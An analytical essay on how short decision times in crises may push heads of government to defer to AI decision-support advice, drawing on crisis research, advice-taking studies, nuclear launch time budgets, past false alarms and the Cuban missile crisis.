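# Short decision times in crises and leaders' reliance on AI advice

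## How a crisis could turn advice into a decision

Before heads of government and military commanders make a decision, their staffs usually gather information, propose courses of action and debate them. Staffs now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of this work. A decision support system is software that provides information or recommendations while a person formally decides. Such systems range from programs that pick out possible targets in drone footage to language models that summarise reports or compare options.

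Speed is a large part of the appeal of AI systems that advise leaders, especially in a crisis, but it also raises a worry. A leader with only minutes to decide may have no time to do anything but adopt the system's recommendation. The leader would still give the order, but the choice would in effect have come from the software. Researchers on crises, advice-taking and automation have each studied part of this problem, mostly separately, and their findings do not all agree.

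### Crisis, decision time and deliberation time

In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, the political scientist Charles Hermann (1969) defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them only a short time before the situation and their choice change, and takes them by surprise. These properties depend on how the decision-makers see the situation, so the number of days they had can be misleading. In 1950 President Truman first met his advisers about the invasion of South Korea on a Sunday evening and committed ground troops early the following Friday. In 1962 President Kennedy took a week, from one Tuesday to the next, to order the blockade of Cuba. Hermann counted both decision times as short, and thought there was some evidence that the officials of 1950 had felt even more hurried than five days would suggest.

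He also hypothesized that such pressure moves the decision up to the highest officials, who can skip the usual procedures. They would have little time to collect new intelligence, so they would rely on things like imperfect analogies with earlier crises or what they already believed about the opponent. An AI system that produces an analysis in seconds would meet their need for quick information, but at a time when they are least able to tell whether the analysis is any good.

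Not all later definitions of a crisis include surprise. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) replaces it with uncertainty, so a danger everyone saw coming can still be a crisis. Hermann called a threat that is grave and urgent but expected "reflexive", and he thought leaders would respond to it faster than to a true crisis because they would use a plan they already had. When the Soviet Union cut off Berlin in June 1948, General Clay called for an airlift to begin the next day. He had already proposed one in April. In such a case, leaders act on advice that is months old. Surprise still seems to matter in practice. Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, compared 81 cases and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they made decisions.

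*Decision time* runs from the moment a government learns that it must choose to the last moment at which it still can. *Deliberation time* is the part of that period in which the leader and advisers can weigh the choice. Suppose a government learns at noon that a hostile convoy will reach a port at six, after which stopping it would mean fighting in a city. The decision time is six hours. If analysts need ninety minutes to confirm the report, the briefing takes half an hour, and orders take an hour to reach the ships, the deliberation time is three hours.

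### Consultation and deference

Leaders *consult* an AI system when they ask it for analysis or a recommendation and then judge the answer. They *defer* to it when they adopt a recommendation because the system gave it, without judging it themselves. The resulting order may be the same either way, so the difference is hard to see from outside.

The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, makes a similar distinction between replacing one's own reasons with an AI's output and adding the output to them. He rejects replacement as a general rule, though there is a serious argument for it: if a system reliably outperforms its user, mixing in the user's own opinion will on average make the answer worse. Lange objects partly because AI systems don't show the hesitation that helps people recognise when an expert is unsure. He proposes that users defer by default to a system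 with a well-established advantage, but hold back if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably did not take into account.

That advice is sensible for a doctor reading scans but harder for a leader to follow in a crisis, because checking the four exceptions takes time. A leader who skips them is left with the default, which is itself doubtful here because nuclear crises are too few and too different from one another to give any system much of a track record.

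Consulting an AI can go wrong in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then the president of Tesla, tried out the company's Autopilot in 2016 and grew so comfortable that he drove past his exits, absorbed in emails and calls. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or the machine has the better record. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of someone driving to work who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late. The driver will think little of it, but many people would stop trusting a satnav that made the same mistake.

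Psychologists measure how far people move towards advice with a simple ratio, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a minister guesses that a besieged garrison can hold out for 40 days, the system's estimate is 60, and the minister settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A minister who stays at 40 scores 0, and one who moves all the way to 60 scores 1. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which the average was 0.39. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 0.38, for forecasters with advice from a company's AI system.

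These averages look moderate but can mislead. Løhre and Halkjelsvik point out that people often do not compromise at all, and scores tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. An average near 0.4 is possible even if many people adopt the advice completely.

The ratio also works only for numerical estimates, so it does not apply to a leader's choice between a blockade and an air strike. It also requires a first estimate, so it cannot be calculated for a leader who never formed a view, which is the case that causes the worry. Finally, a score of 1 does not distinguish a leader who gave up thinking from one persuaded by a good argument. The cruder measures used for yes-or-no choices have this last problem too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that neither the rate at which people agree with an AI nor the rate at which they switch to its answer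 shows whether they were right to do so.

### Who receives AI advice now

The documented users are mostly military staffs. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used the Maven Smart System, which analyses large volumes of data and drone video and suggests targets, to provide intelligence support for operations in Ukraine. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported on Maven's part in the strikes on Iran. In July 2024, Japan's Ministry of Defense listed "assisting commanders in making decisions" among the uses of AI in its first basic policy on the subject. In the nuclear field, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes an increasing reliance on automated detection, early-warning systems and AI-assisted scenario analysis.

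A president or prime minister may see an AI system's output only as a paragraph in a briefing, under an analyst's name. The analyst may then be the one who defers to the system. If the analyst accepts the output in a hurry, the leader can carefully weigh what seems to be the analyst's opinion even though nobody has judged the system's recommendation.

No study has yet observed a head of government accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation under a crisis deadline. Everything that follows about leaders is therefore inferred from studies of officers, officials, professional forecasters and, very often, volunteers paid a few dollars.

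### The chain from tempo to deference

The worry is really a chain of five claims, and each of them could be false while the others are true.

1. *Tempo rises.* Events and opposing moves follow one another faster. A dated log of moves and replies would show this.
2. *Deliberation time shrinks.* This does not follow automatically. If software cuts the ninety minutes of confirmation in the convoy example to ten, the leader has gained more than an hour. An observer would have to clock the time left for weighing the choice, and not just the pace of events.
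3. *The leader forms no independent view.* To establish this, somebody would have to ask the leader for a preference before the recommendation arrives, and get either no answer or one the leader cannot give reasons for.
4. *Checking the advice costs more than accepting it.* Here one would compare the time a competent check takes with the time available, and see whether people stop checking as the second falls below the first.
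5. *The recommendation becomes the decision.* The leader adopts it, does so even when it is wrong, and does so more often with little time than with plenty. Cases in which the system was right prove nothing here, because a leader who thought hard would have made the same choice.

The claim about the cost of checking has the most theory behind it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI and accept the result, or hand it over and check. If the AI succeeds with probability *a*, the worker succeeds with probability *w*, and a check catches a share *c* of the AI's errors, which the worker then redoes, a checked task succeeds with probability

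*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w*

In Huang and colleagues' standard example, *a* is 0.65 and *w* is 0.75. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked gives the worst result, 0.65, while working alone gives 0.75. Checking the answer gives about 0.78 if the check catches half the errors and 0.91 if it catches all of them. But under a tight limit on time and attention, some workers who would otherwise have done the job themselves accept the AI's answer unchecked, because they can no longer finish alone and are too poor at spotting errors for a check to be worth the effort. Nobody in the model is biased or trusts the machine too much, so the chain could hold even for leaders who are immune to automation bias.

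This result comes from a mathematical model, not data, and it leaves out an option leaders have. The worker in the model has to produce an answer, whereas a leader can often choose not to act. High stakes should also encourage checking. In the model, checking is worth more when failure has worse consequences, and Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people solving mazes with a simulated AI followed its mistakes less when a right answer paid more. Few decisions have higher stakes than going to war, so if tedium were the only thing that kept people from checking, leaders should check more than anyone. The argument therefore probably needs the stronger premise that a crisis leaves too little time for an adequate check, however much the leader wants one.

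People's reports about their own work only partly fit this picture. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants described putting completion ahead of understanding when they were short of time. But they also described checking more when more was at stake, and much of their hands-off behaviour was a deliberate choice to focus elsewhere. However, they had not noticed some of their lapses at the time, so a leader's assurance that they weighed the advice is weak evidence that they did.

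### Rival predictions

Hurried leaders might instead ignore the AI's advice. According to *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, time pressure tends to favour feelings over facts, and leaders whose instincts have carried them to power come to trust those instincts over abstract data. The article is mainly about personalist rulers, who surround themselves with loyalists, but the point may apply more widely. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did.

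Pogrebna and Paul describe a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers played through a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants trusted AI output when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it did not. An observer who only counted how often they agreed with the AI would have mistaken this for deference. One exercise is weak evidence about real leaders, but it goes against the claim that people under pressure have no view of their own.

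The leader might also freeze. Hermann expected crisis decisions to tend towards under-reaction or over-reaction, and letting a deadline pass without choosing is an extreme under-reaction. But inaction has other causes too. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the United States made no decision until Soviet troops had changed the situation, which Hermann attributed to the US government's preoccupation with the attack on Suez. The general literature on automation doesn't settle how haste affects people either. Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints and stress can make automation bias worse or milder.

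The predictions differ in a suitably designed case. Suppose a leader has recorded a preference for a blockade, the system then recommends an air strike, and ten minutes remain to decide. If the leader orders the blockade, they either ignored the advice or weighed it and were not convinced. If they give no order, that suggests they froze. If they order the air strike, they either deferred to the system or were persuaded by it, and telling which requires knowing that the recommendation was bad and that the leader had the means to see that. The same case then has to be run again with ten hours to decide. If just as many leaders switch to the air strike, the short deadline was not the reason they switched.

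## Working out how much time a decision really has

Whether a leader has time to judge a recommendation is partly a matter of arithmetic. Planners can turn the sum for the convoy into a general time budget, which starts from the last useful moment for an action and subtracts every step that uses up time without anyone weighing the choice:

deliberation time = time until the last useful moment − detection − assessment − convening − briefing − transmission and execution

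Detection is the time before anybody notices the event, and assessment is the time spent establishing that it is real. Convening is the time it takes to get the leader and advisers into one room or onto one call. Transmission is the time the order takes to reach the people who carry it out, and execution is the time they then need.

Each option in a crisis has its own last useful moment. A government can miss its chance to stop a convoy at sea and still have days to decide whether to blockade the port. The available time can also begin before the event. In an instruction quoted by the Nautilus Institute, US Strategic Command defines strategic warning as notice that may come minutes, hours, days or longer before hostilities. A staff that uses this notice to locate the advisers and update the options has less to do once the crisis begins.

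### A land-based missile attack on the United States

Nuclear attack is the best-documented case. The US military keeps the option of launch under attack, which means firing its land-based missiles after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads land. To use it, a president would have to decide while the enemy missiles were in the air.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), the US warning system would detect a launch within three minutes, and the crews on duty would then have no more than three or four minutes to decide whether the warning was genuine and pass it on. Senior officers would confer and brief the president for a minute at most.

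Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes the steps that follow a president's decision to launch. Checking the president's identity code takes a few seconds, preparing and sending the order takes a couple of minutes, and the launch crews' checklist takes a little over a minute. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the decision. The missiles also have to get clear of the area under attack. According to a 1975 Project RAND report, among documents released by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

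With the slower of these figures, the budget looks like this, in minutes:

| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile close to shore |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection | −3 | −3 |
| Assessment | −4 | −4 |
| Briefing | −1 | −1 |
| Order, launch and climb | −7 | −7 |
| Left for convening and deliberation | 15 | 0 |

Published estimates of the president's own share of the time are all below 15 minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives at most 12, and probably much less. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it below 10. Blair writes that in some high-threat situations the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and the president may have six minutes or less to decide. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis gives the lowest estimate, two to three minutes at best.

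Some sources give longer times, but these cover more steps. The defence site War on the Rocks gives 25 minutes, which is the time left after a five-minute launch sequence and includes detection, assessment and communication as well as the decision.

The time needed to gather advisers probably explains part of the gap between 15 minutes and the lower estimates, though none of these sources gives a figure for it. Blair reports that over the previous decade, missile launches by North Korea and other countries set off emergency conferences that key advisers often heard about too late. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. A president must either lose deliberation time waiting for the defense secretary or deliberate without the secretary.

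The agreement on 12 minutes is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the Union of Concerned Scientists and Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, both took the number from reports by Global Zero, a disarmament group that Blair co-founded. Lewis has therefore given both the 12-minute ceiling and the two-to-three-minute estimate. Both figures use the same flight time, so the difference must come from assumptions about how long the other steps take. Plans to fit an AI consultation into this interval should use the low figure, since a staff cannot count on everything going smoothly.

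All these figures measure the time available to save the missiles in their silos. A president can always wait longer to decide whether to retaliate, because submarines at sea would survive the attack and could fire later. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study that Congress ordered, Chambers, Warden and colleagues conclude that the pressure to fire before impact would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, a scenario they consider extremely unlikely. A country that gave up launch under attack would not face this deadline.

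### Submarine-launched and hypersonic missiles

A launch from a submarine close to the coast cuts the flight time to about 15 minutes without shortening any other step, so the remainder in the table falls to zero. If assessment, briefing and launch were faster, three or four minutes would remain. The time left also depends on the target. If the warheads are aimed at Washington rather than the silos, the president only has to get the order out in time, which takes a couple of minutes and leaves about five for convening and deliberation. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time.

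Flight times could be even shorter if submarines fired their missiles on a low, flat path instead of the usual high arc. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing missiles flown this way could reach bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away in roughly the time that land-based missiles need just to launch. A president would then have no time to think, however the other steps were rearranged. But hitting hardened targets such as silos would have required a manoeuvring warhead, and the CIA (1982) expected Soviet submarines to use standard trajectories even if they moved closer to the United States.

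Tracy and Wright (2021) conclude in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* that hypersonic gliders are unlikely to reduce response time much, despite their reputation for eliminating warning time. A rocket lifts these weapons to great speed before they glide through the upper atmosphere. Tracy and Wright simulated a glider and a ballistic missile launched on identical rockets. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived a little sooner than a ballistic missile on the usual arc, but later than one on a depressed trajectory, because air resistance kept slowing it down. Satellites would detect the launch and most of the glide.

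That seems right about flight time but seems to overestimate the time left to assess an attack. Chambers and colleagues explain that US procedures require two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. Tracy and Wright themselves say that the curvature of the Earth hides a low-flying glider from ground radar until it is within a few hundred kilometres. At three kilometres a second, a glider covers 500 kilometres in under three minutes. A president who insisted on radar confirmation would get it too late to launch the silo missiles, even though the glider had taken almost as long to arrive as an ordinary warhead.

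### Three kinds of deadline

Some deadlines are *physical*, such as when a warhead lands or a convoy docks, and nobody can postpone them. An *opponent's deadline* depends on what another government does when the time runs out, so leaders facing an ultimatum have to judge that government's intentions as well as keep track of the time left. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands, refused a Russian request for more time, and declared war three days after the deadline. In November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the date pass.

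A *self-imposed deadline* comes from pressures on the leader's own side, such as the evening news, an impatient ally or the fear of looking slow. Delay may still do real harm. Chambers and colleagues consider how a president might respond after an enemy had used nuclear weapons in a regional war. The military position might be getting worse, more strikes might follow, and allied support might waver. This would create pressure to respond within hours or a few days, but the risk of waiting would rise gradually, and the choice would not disappear at any defined moment. If staff turn that rising risk into "we must answer by midnight", the president may mistake midnight for a physical limit.

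Procedures can have the same effect. General Lee Butler, who once commanded US strategic forces, said official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but that planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Blair calls this pressure "jamming" and reports that it still featured in exercises after President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launching on warning. A deadline that applies to silo missiles in a massive attack thus becomes the usual deadline for any alarm.

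Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 experts, give a milder account. They found that the scripts for emergency conferences had become more conversational and that training focused less on a massive attack. They also say that officials can go back and forth between assessing the situation and revising the options, rather than moving in a straight line from warning to launch, as is commonly assumed. Neither account is neutral, since Blair was a long-standing critic of the system and many of the experts had helped to run it. Better scripts would not necessarily remove the expectation of a quick answer.

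Staff can tell these deadlines apart by asking what will become impossible at the stated moment and who could change that. They should ask before anyone consults an AI system, because a recommendation prepared for a six-minute deadline may be poor advice if the real limit is two days.

### How four false alarms ended

On 9 November 1979 the US missile warning system displayed a Soviet attack because it was running a test scenario. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. Both times, officers compared the displays with data directly from the satellites and radars and found no missiles. During one of these alarms (accounts differ on which), an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when the aide called again to say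 that other warning systems showed nothing.

The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that in two US false alarms, probably the two discussed above, the warning crews took eight minutes to sort out confusing data and lost their posts for taking that long. In the budget above, eight minutes of assessment would cut the time left in a land-based attack from 15 minutes to 11. In a submarine attack, time would run out before the president heard anything. Still, the crews reached the right answer, and punishing crews for slowness encourages the next one to accept what the screen shows.

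On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of one US missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, could not check the reports against a second sensor, because Soviet radar could not yet have detected missiles at that distance. Within minutes he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had in fact caused the false alarm. Petrov later described his judgement as about fifty-fifty. He is the standard example of a person who was right to overrule a machine, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a genuine attack that began with five missiles.

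In January 1995 US and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket to study the aurora. Brown and Lewis recount that it set off Russia's early-warning system and that aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to command nuclear weapons. Of these four alarms, only this one reached a head of state. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. They kept tracking the rocket until it was clear that it was not heading for Russia.

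Chambers and colleagues find this record reassuring. People caught every past false missile warning before a US president had to decide whether to launch, and the two-sensor rule, the analysts and the conferences provide further checks. They judge a massive launch in response to a non-existent attack extremely unlikely. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that nobody can be certain of a nuclear attack until the warheads explode. It also points out that NASA managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, yet two were lost in 135 flights. Even if half of all such alarms ended in disaster, four in a row would end safely one time in sixteen. The real odds are surely much better than that, but four alarms are too few to estimate them.

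In 1979, 1980 and 1995, people checked the alarms against a further observation, which took time to obtain. In the two American cases, this worked because the sensors were independent of the faulty display. An AI system that merged every source into a single verdict might save minutes of assessment but also remove the comparison that exposed the error.

### Seconds to judge a missile: India and Pakistan, May 2025

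During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India struck Nur Khan, an air base near Islamabad. That July, Rana Sanaullah, a political adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in an interview that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. He warned that a misreading could have started a nuclear war.

The figure is physically plausible. A BrahMos travels at nearly three times the speed of sound, or about a kilometre a second, and a radar near the ground first detects a low-flying missile when it is a few tens of kilometres away. But Sanaullah was a politician speaking two months later, so his remark is weak evidence of what happened in the command centre.

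Even if the number is exact, it describes the time available for assessing the missile, not for deliberating about a response. Radar shows a missile's path but not its contents, so even with an extra minute, Pakistan could not have known whether the warhead was nuclear until it landed. Pakistan also did not have to decide on nuclear retaliation before the impact. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported in 2016 that Pakistan stored its warheads separately from its missiles, and if that was still so, Pakistan could not have launched one within 45 seconds. The danger was that somebody would assume the worst and begin preparing a nuclear response, and Pakistan's leaders had longer than 45 seconds to prevent that.

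### Are crises getting faster?

The introduction to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 essay collection, warns that new technologies shorten the time available in crises and increase the flow of data. It doesn't measure these effects, and it also notes that surveillance from space can give leaders extra time. In *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) likewise expect new technologies to help deliberation in some situations and harm it in others.

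The individual steps in the nuclear case do not show a general speed-up. Land-based missiles still take about half an hour to reach their targets. Warning times have increased. Early radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, while a system that detects a launch within three minutes gives about 27. Until 1991, US bombers stood ready to take off within 15 minutes, and they now need up to a day.

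Chambers and colleagues, however, found that US agencies watch less closely for signs of nuclear preparations than they did during the Cold War, and that advanced cruise missiles and manoeuvring weapons are harder to detect in time. Blair adds that because there are more missile launches to track, presidents now hear of ambiguous ones that warning crews would once have handled without telling them. Hearing earlier gives a president more time to decide, but with less reliable information.

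AI most clearly speeds up reporting and targeting. Durkalec and colleagues describe how machine learning can sift large volumes of surveillance data and turn them into targeting information, as Maven does. Faster reports can give a leader more decisions to make each day, but faster reporting alone doesn't mean that any of those decisions must be made sooner.

Leaders' own decisions have not obviously become faster. India has responded with force to three major attacks that it blamed on militants based in Pakistan. It took 11 days to respond after the attack at Uri in 2016, 12 days after Pulwama in 2019 and 15 days after Pahalgam in 2025. Truman's decision on Korea in 1950 was quicker, taking five days. These few cases don't prove a trend, and they show only how long the first response took. The 2025 fighting lasted four days. To learn whether leaders now respond to one another faster, historians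 would have to time each reply in that fighting and in earlier crises. So far, the evidence of a severe shortage of time is much stronger for the officers who assess warnings than for the leaders they report to.

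## Estimating what extra deliberation is worth: the Cuban missile crisis

A time budget shows how long a leader can deliberate, but a staff also has to judge whether another hour or day is worth what it costs. As a rough formula:

value of waiting = (chance that the extra time changes the choice × how much better the new choice is) − cost of the delay

Nobody can estimate these terms during a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a good case for estimating them afterwards because President Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings. On 14 October, an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on the 16th and announced a naval blockade on the 22nd. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on the 28th. Kennedy and about fifteen advisers, who became known as ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National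 Security Council), debated how to respond.

### The move from an air strike to a blockade

At the first meeting, shortly before noon on 16 October, Secretary of State Dean Rusk described two options, a quick air strike or a build-up of warnings and diplomatic pressure. Most of the discussion that followed was about the strike, and by the end Kennedy was close to choosing one, according to the transcript from the JFK Library. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, meaning an attack on the missile sites. He left open whether to bomb Cuban airfields as well, or to invade. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, likewise wrote in his note of the meeting that Kennedy was certain the United States should at least destroy all the known missiles (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, 1962).

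*Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, transcribed by Naftali and Zelikow, records that the group met again that evening. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, suggested a blockade combined with open surveillance, though he thought it had major defects. He told the others, "I don't believe we have considered the consequences". He asked the State and Defense departments to write down the alternatives and their likely results overnight, but Kennedy went on preparing for a strike.

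On 17 October the advisers met without Kennedy, who was campaigning in Connecticut, and discussed a blockade in detail for the first time. The next morning they learned of sites for missiles with twice the range of those already found. The news at first made them more warlike. McNamara told Kennedy that the only military action worth considering was a full invasion, yet by the end of the same meeting he was leaning towards a blockade. That night, about sixty hours after the first meeting, Kennedy dictated a note saying that opinion had obviously switched from a strike to a blockade.

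The small, clean strike that had attracted Kennedy on the first day no longer looked possible. The Joint Chiefs opposed hitting the missile sites alone, because Cuban aircraft could then attack the United States. Each group of targets they added would kill more Cubans and Russians and bring the operation closer to an invasion. Advisers also worried that a surprise attack would divide NATO, look like another Pearl Harbor and give the Soviets an excuse to seize West Berlin. A blockade did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba, but it did not require the United States to shoot first, and Kennedy could still order a strike later.

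The same days of discussion did not persuade the chiefs. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) reproduces the chiefs' meeting with Kennedy on 19 October, at which they urged a massive surprise attack on military targets in Cuba. They disagreed among themselves only about an invasion. General Curtis LeMay of the air force said that a blockade would "lead right into war" and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Admiral George Anderson of the navy warned that a blockade would give the Soviets time to finish assembling the missiles. Kennedy answered that the Soviets could not let the United States kill a lot of Russians without responding, and that they would probably move against Berlin.

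On 20 October Taylor and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, argued once more for a strike, but Kennedy chose the blockade. By then he had an intelligence estimate that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through, which McNamara cited in the *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting*, on the site JFK: The Last Speech (2026). Better figures for the strike came a day later, which supported Kennedy's decision but were too late to explain it. In Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Taylor says that the military could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles. The known missiles were probably no more than 60 per cent of the total, so even a very successful first strike would have destroyed only about 54 per cent of all the missiles.

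### Where the time came from

Secrecy gave Kennedy much of his time to deliberate, because he did not have to answer the Soviets as long as they did not know that Washington had found the missiles. On the first morning, McNamara guessed that the secret would hold for about a week, and Kennedy thought they had two or three days. It held for six days, until Kennedy's broadcast on the Monday evening, because the group worked hard to keep it. Bundy suggested describing the meetings as "intensive budget review sessions". Kennedy kept to his public schedule, and when he had to break off a campaign tour on 20 October, he pretended to have a cold, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* recounts.

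Secrecy protected the deliberation but also limited it. The government could tell few State Department officials about the missiles, and it could not consult its allies without risking a leak.

The group had more time because the missiles did not yet seem ready to fire. In the transcript of the first CIA briefing, Kennedy asks whether the missile in the photograph is ready to fire, and an analyst says it is not. That evening the CIA's deputy director, General Marshall Carter, estimated that all the known missiles could be operational within two weeks, but warned that one might be ready much sooner. McNamara wanted the group to agree that any air strike had to come before the missiles were operational. Under that rule the deadline came quickly, because on 19 October analysts judged two of the sites already operational, although McNamara doubted it.

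The group kept talking, partly because the deadline had never been as firm as McNamara made it sound. It depended on a guess about whether the Soviets would fire, though it looked like a physical limit. Rusk had objected on the first morning that a Soviet launch from Cuba would mean general nuclear war, whatever state a particular missile was in. The chiefs were willing to attack even if the missiles were operational.

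Kennedy's patience is harder to assess. According to George, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, one of Kennedy's first decisions was not to let anyone hurry him. But in the recordings of 16 October, he said in the morning that they could not wait two weeks and in the evening that he did not want to waste any time. Some of the restraint came from the military. McNamara explained that analysts still had to interpret new photographs and turn them into target folders for the pilots, which made Saturday 20 October the earliest practical date for a strike. Taylor saw no hurry and urged Kennedy not to set a date. Even on the 19th, LeMay preferred striking the following Tuesday rather than that Sunday.

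Kennedy had several days to change his mind partly because preparing targets was slow. Targeting software such as Maven shortens that step. With such a system, the air force might have been able to offer him a strike on the first evening, when he still favoured one. To get the same time to reconsider, he would have had to choose to wait.

### The warheads Washington did not know about

The argument that delay prevented a catastrophe rests mainly on the Soviet nuclear warheads in Cuba, which the Americans learned about much later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* counts 158 there by the time of the blockade. The National Security Archive lists the same number, with 98 for short-range weapons and bombers, 36 for the medium-range missiles and 24 for the longer-range ones. It also lists four more for submarine torpedoes, which would explain why the Nuclear Museum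 and others give 162.

A strike on 20 October would have faced fewer warheads. According to the Archive, the 24 warheads for the longer-range missiles did not reach Cuba until 25 October and never left their ship. That leaves at most 134, and the Archive is also unsure when the short-range warheads arrived.

American analysts spotted launchers for the short-range Luna rocket on 25 October, but US policymakers learned only in 1992 that its nuclear warheads had been in Cuba too (Wellerstein, 2012, *About those nukes in Cuba*). A participant recalled in Time that on 27 October the CIA still believed the warheads for the larger missiles had not arrived. An invading army would have met about 42,000 Soviet soldiers. The Pentagon estimated that American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion would reach 18,500 even without nuclear explosions, according to documents published by the National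 Security Archive.

These facts support a counterfactual in which Kennedy has to decide on the first day and nuclear war follows. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy orders a strike | On 16 October he said he was certain to attack the missile sites | He would have given the order if he had had to decide that day |
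| Some missiles survive | Taylor told him no strike would destroy everything | The number left, and whether their crews would have fired |
| An invasion follows | Taylor, McNamara and the air commander thought this inevitable on 21 October | Kennedy would have agreed to it |
| Soviet troops use nuclear weapons | Warheads were in Cuba | They were ready for use, and officers would have used them |
| The war spreads | Officials expected the Soviets to respond, possibly in Berlin or Turkey | How far either side would have gone |

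The first step is fairly well supported. Kennedy later said of deciding within twenty-four hours, "I don't think we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did." He said this after the crisis had ended well, but his words on the first day support it. The Federation of American Scientists considers the fourth and fifth steps likely if the United States had invaded, which is reasonable but can't be tested. If there had been an even chance that a strike would lead to an invasion, that an invasion would lead to Soviet nuclear use, and that nuclear use would lead to a wider war, the chance of the wider war would have been one in eight. These odds are invented, and a strike could have led to war by other routes, such as an attack on Berlin. But even a one-in-eight chance of a wider war would have made sixty hours of talk extremely valuable.

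Kennedy's advisers asked about warheads from the first day, but even with extra days to deliberate, they never established that the warheads were in Cuba. The extra days helped because they led Kennedy to a first move that did not set off the danger and left him able to try something else. An AI system consulted on 16 October would have had the same photographs. It could have warned that warheads might be present, as McNamara did, but it could not have confirmed that they were, however quickly it answered.

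### What the delay cost

The missiles became usable while the group talked. On 16 October, none of the missiles in the first photographs seemed ready. By the 21st the CIA estimated that between 8 and 12 were operational, and by the 27th analysts could see missiles on their launchers. Taylor had warned that time favoured the Soviets, and he was right about the missiles. The president's speech on the 22nd also gave up the surprise that the chiefs considered essential. If Khrushchev had refused to give way, Kennedy would have had to attack a better-prepared enemy, and historians might now cite October 1962 as a warning against talking too long.

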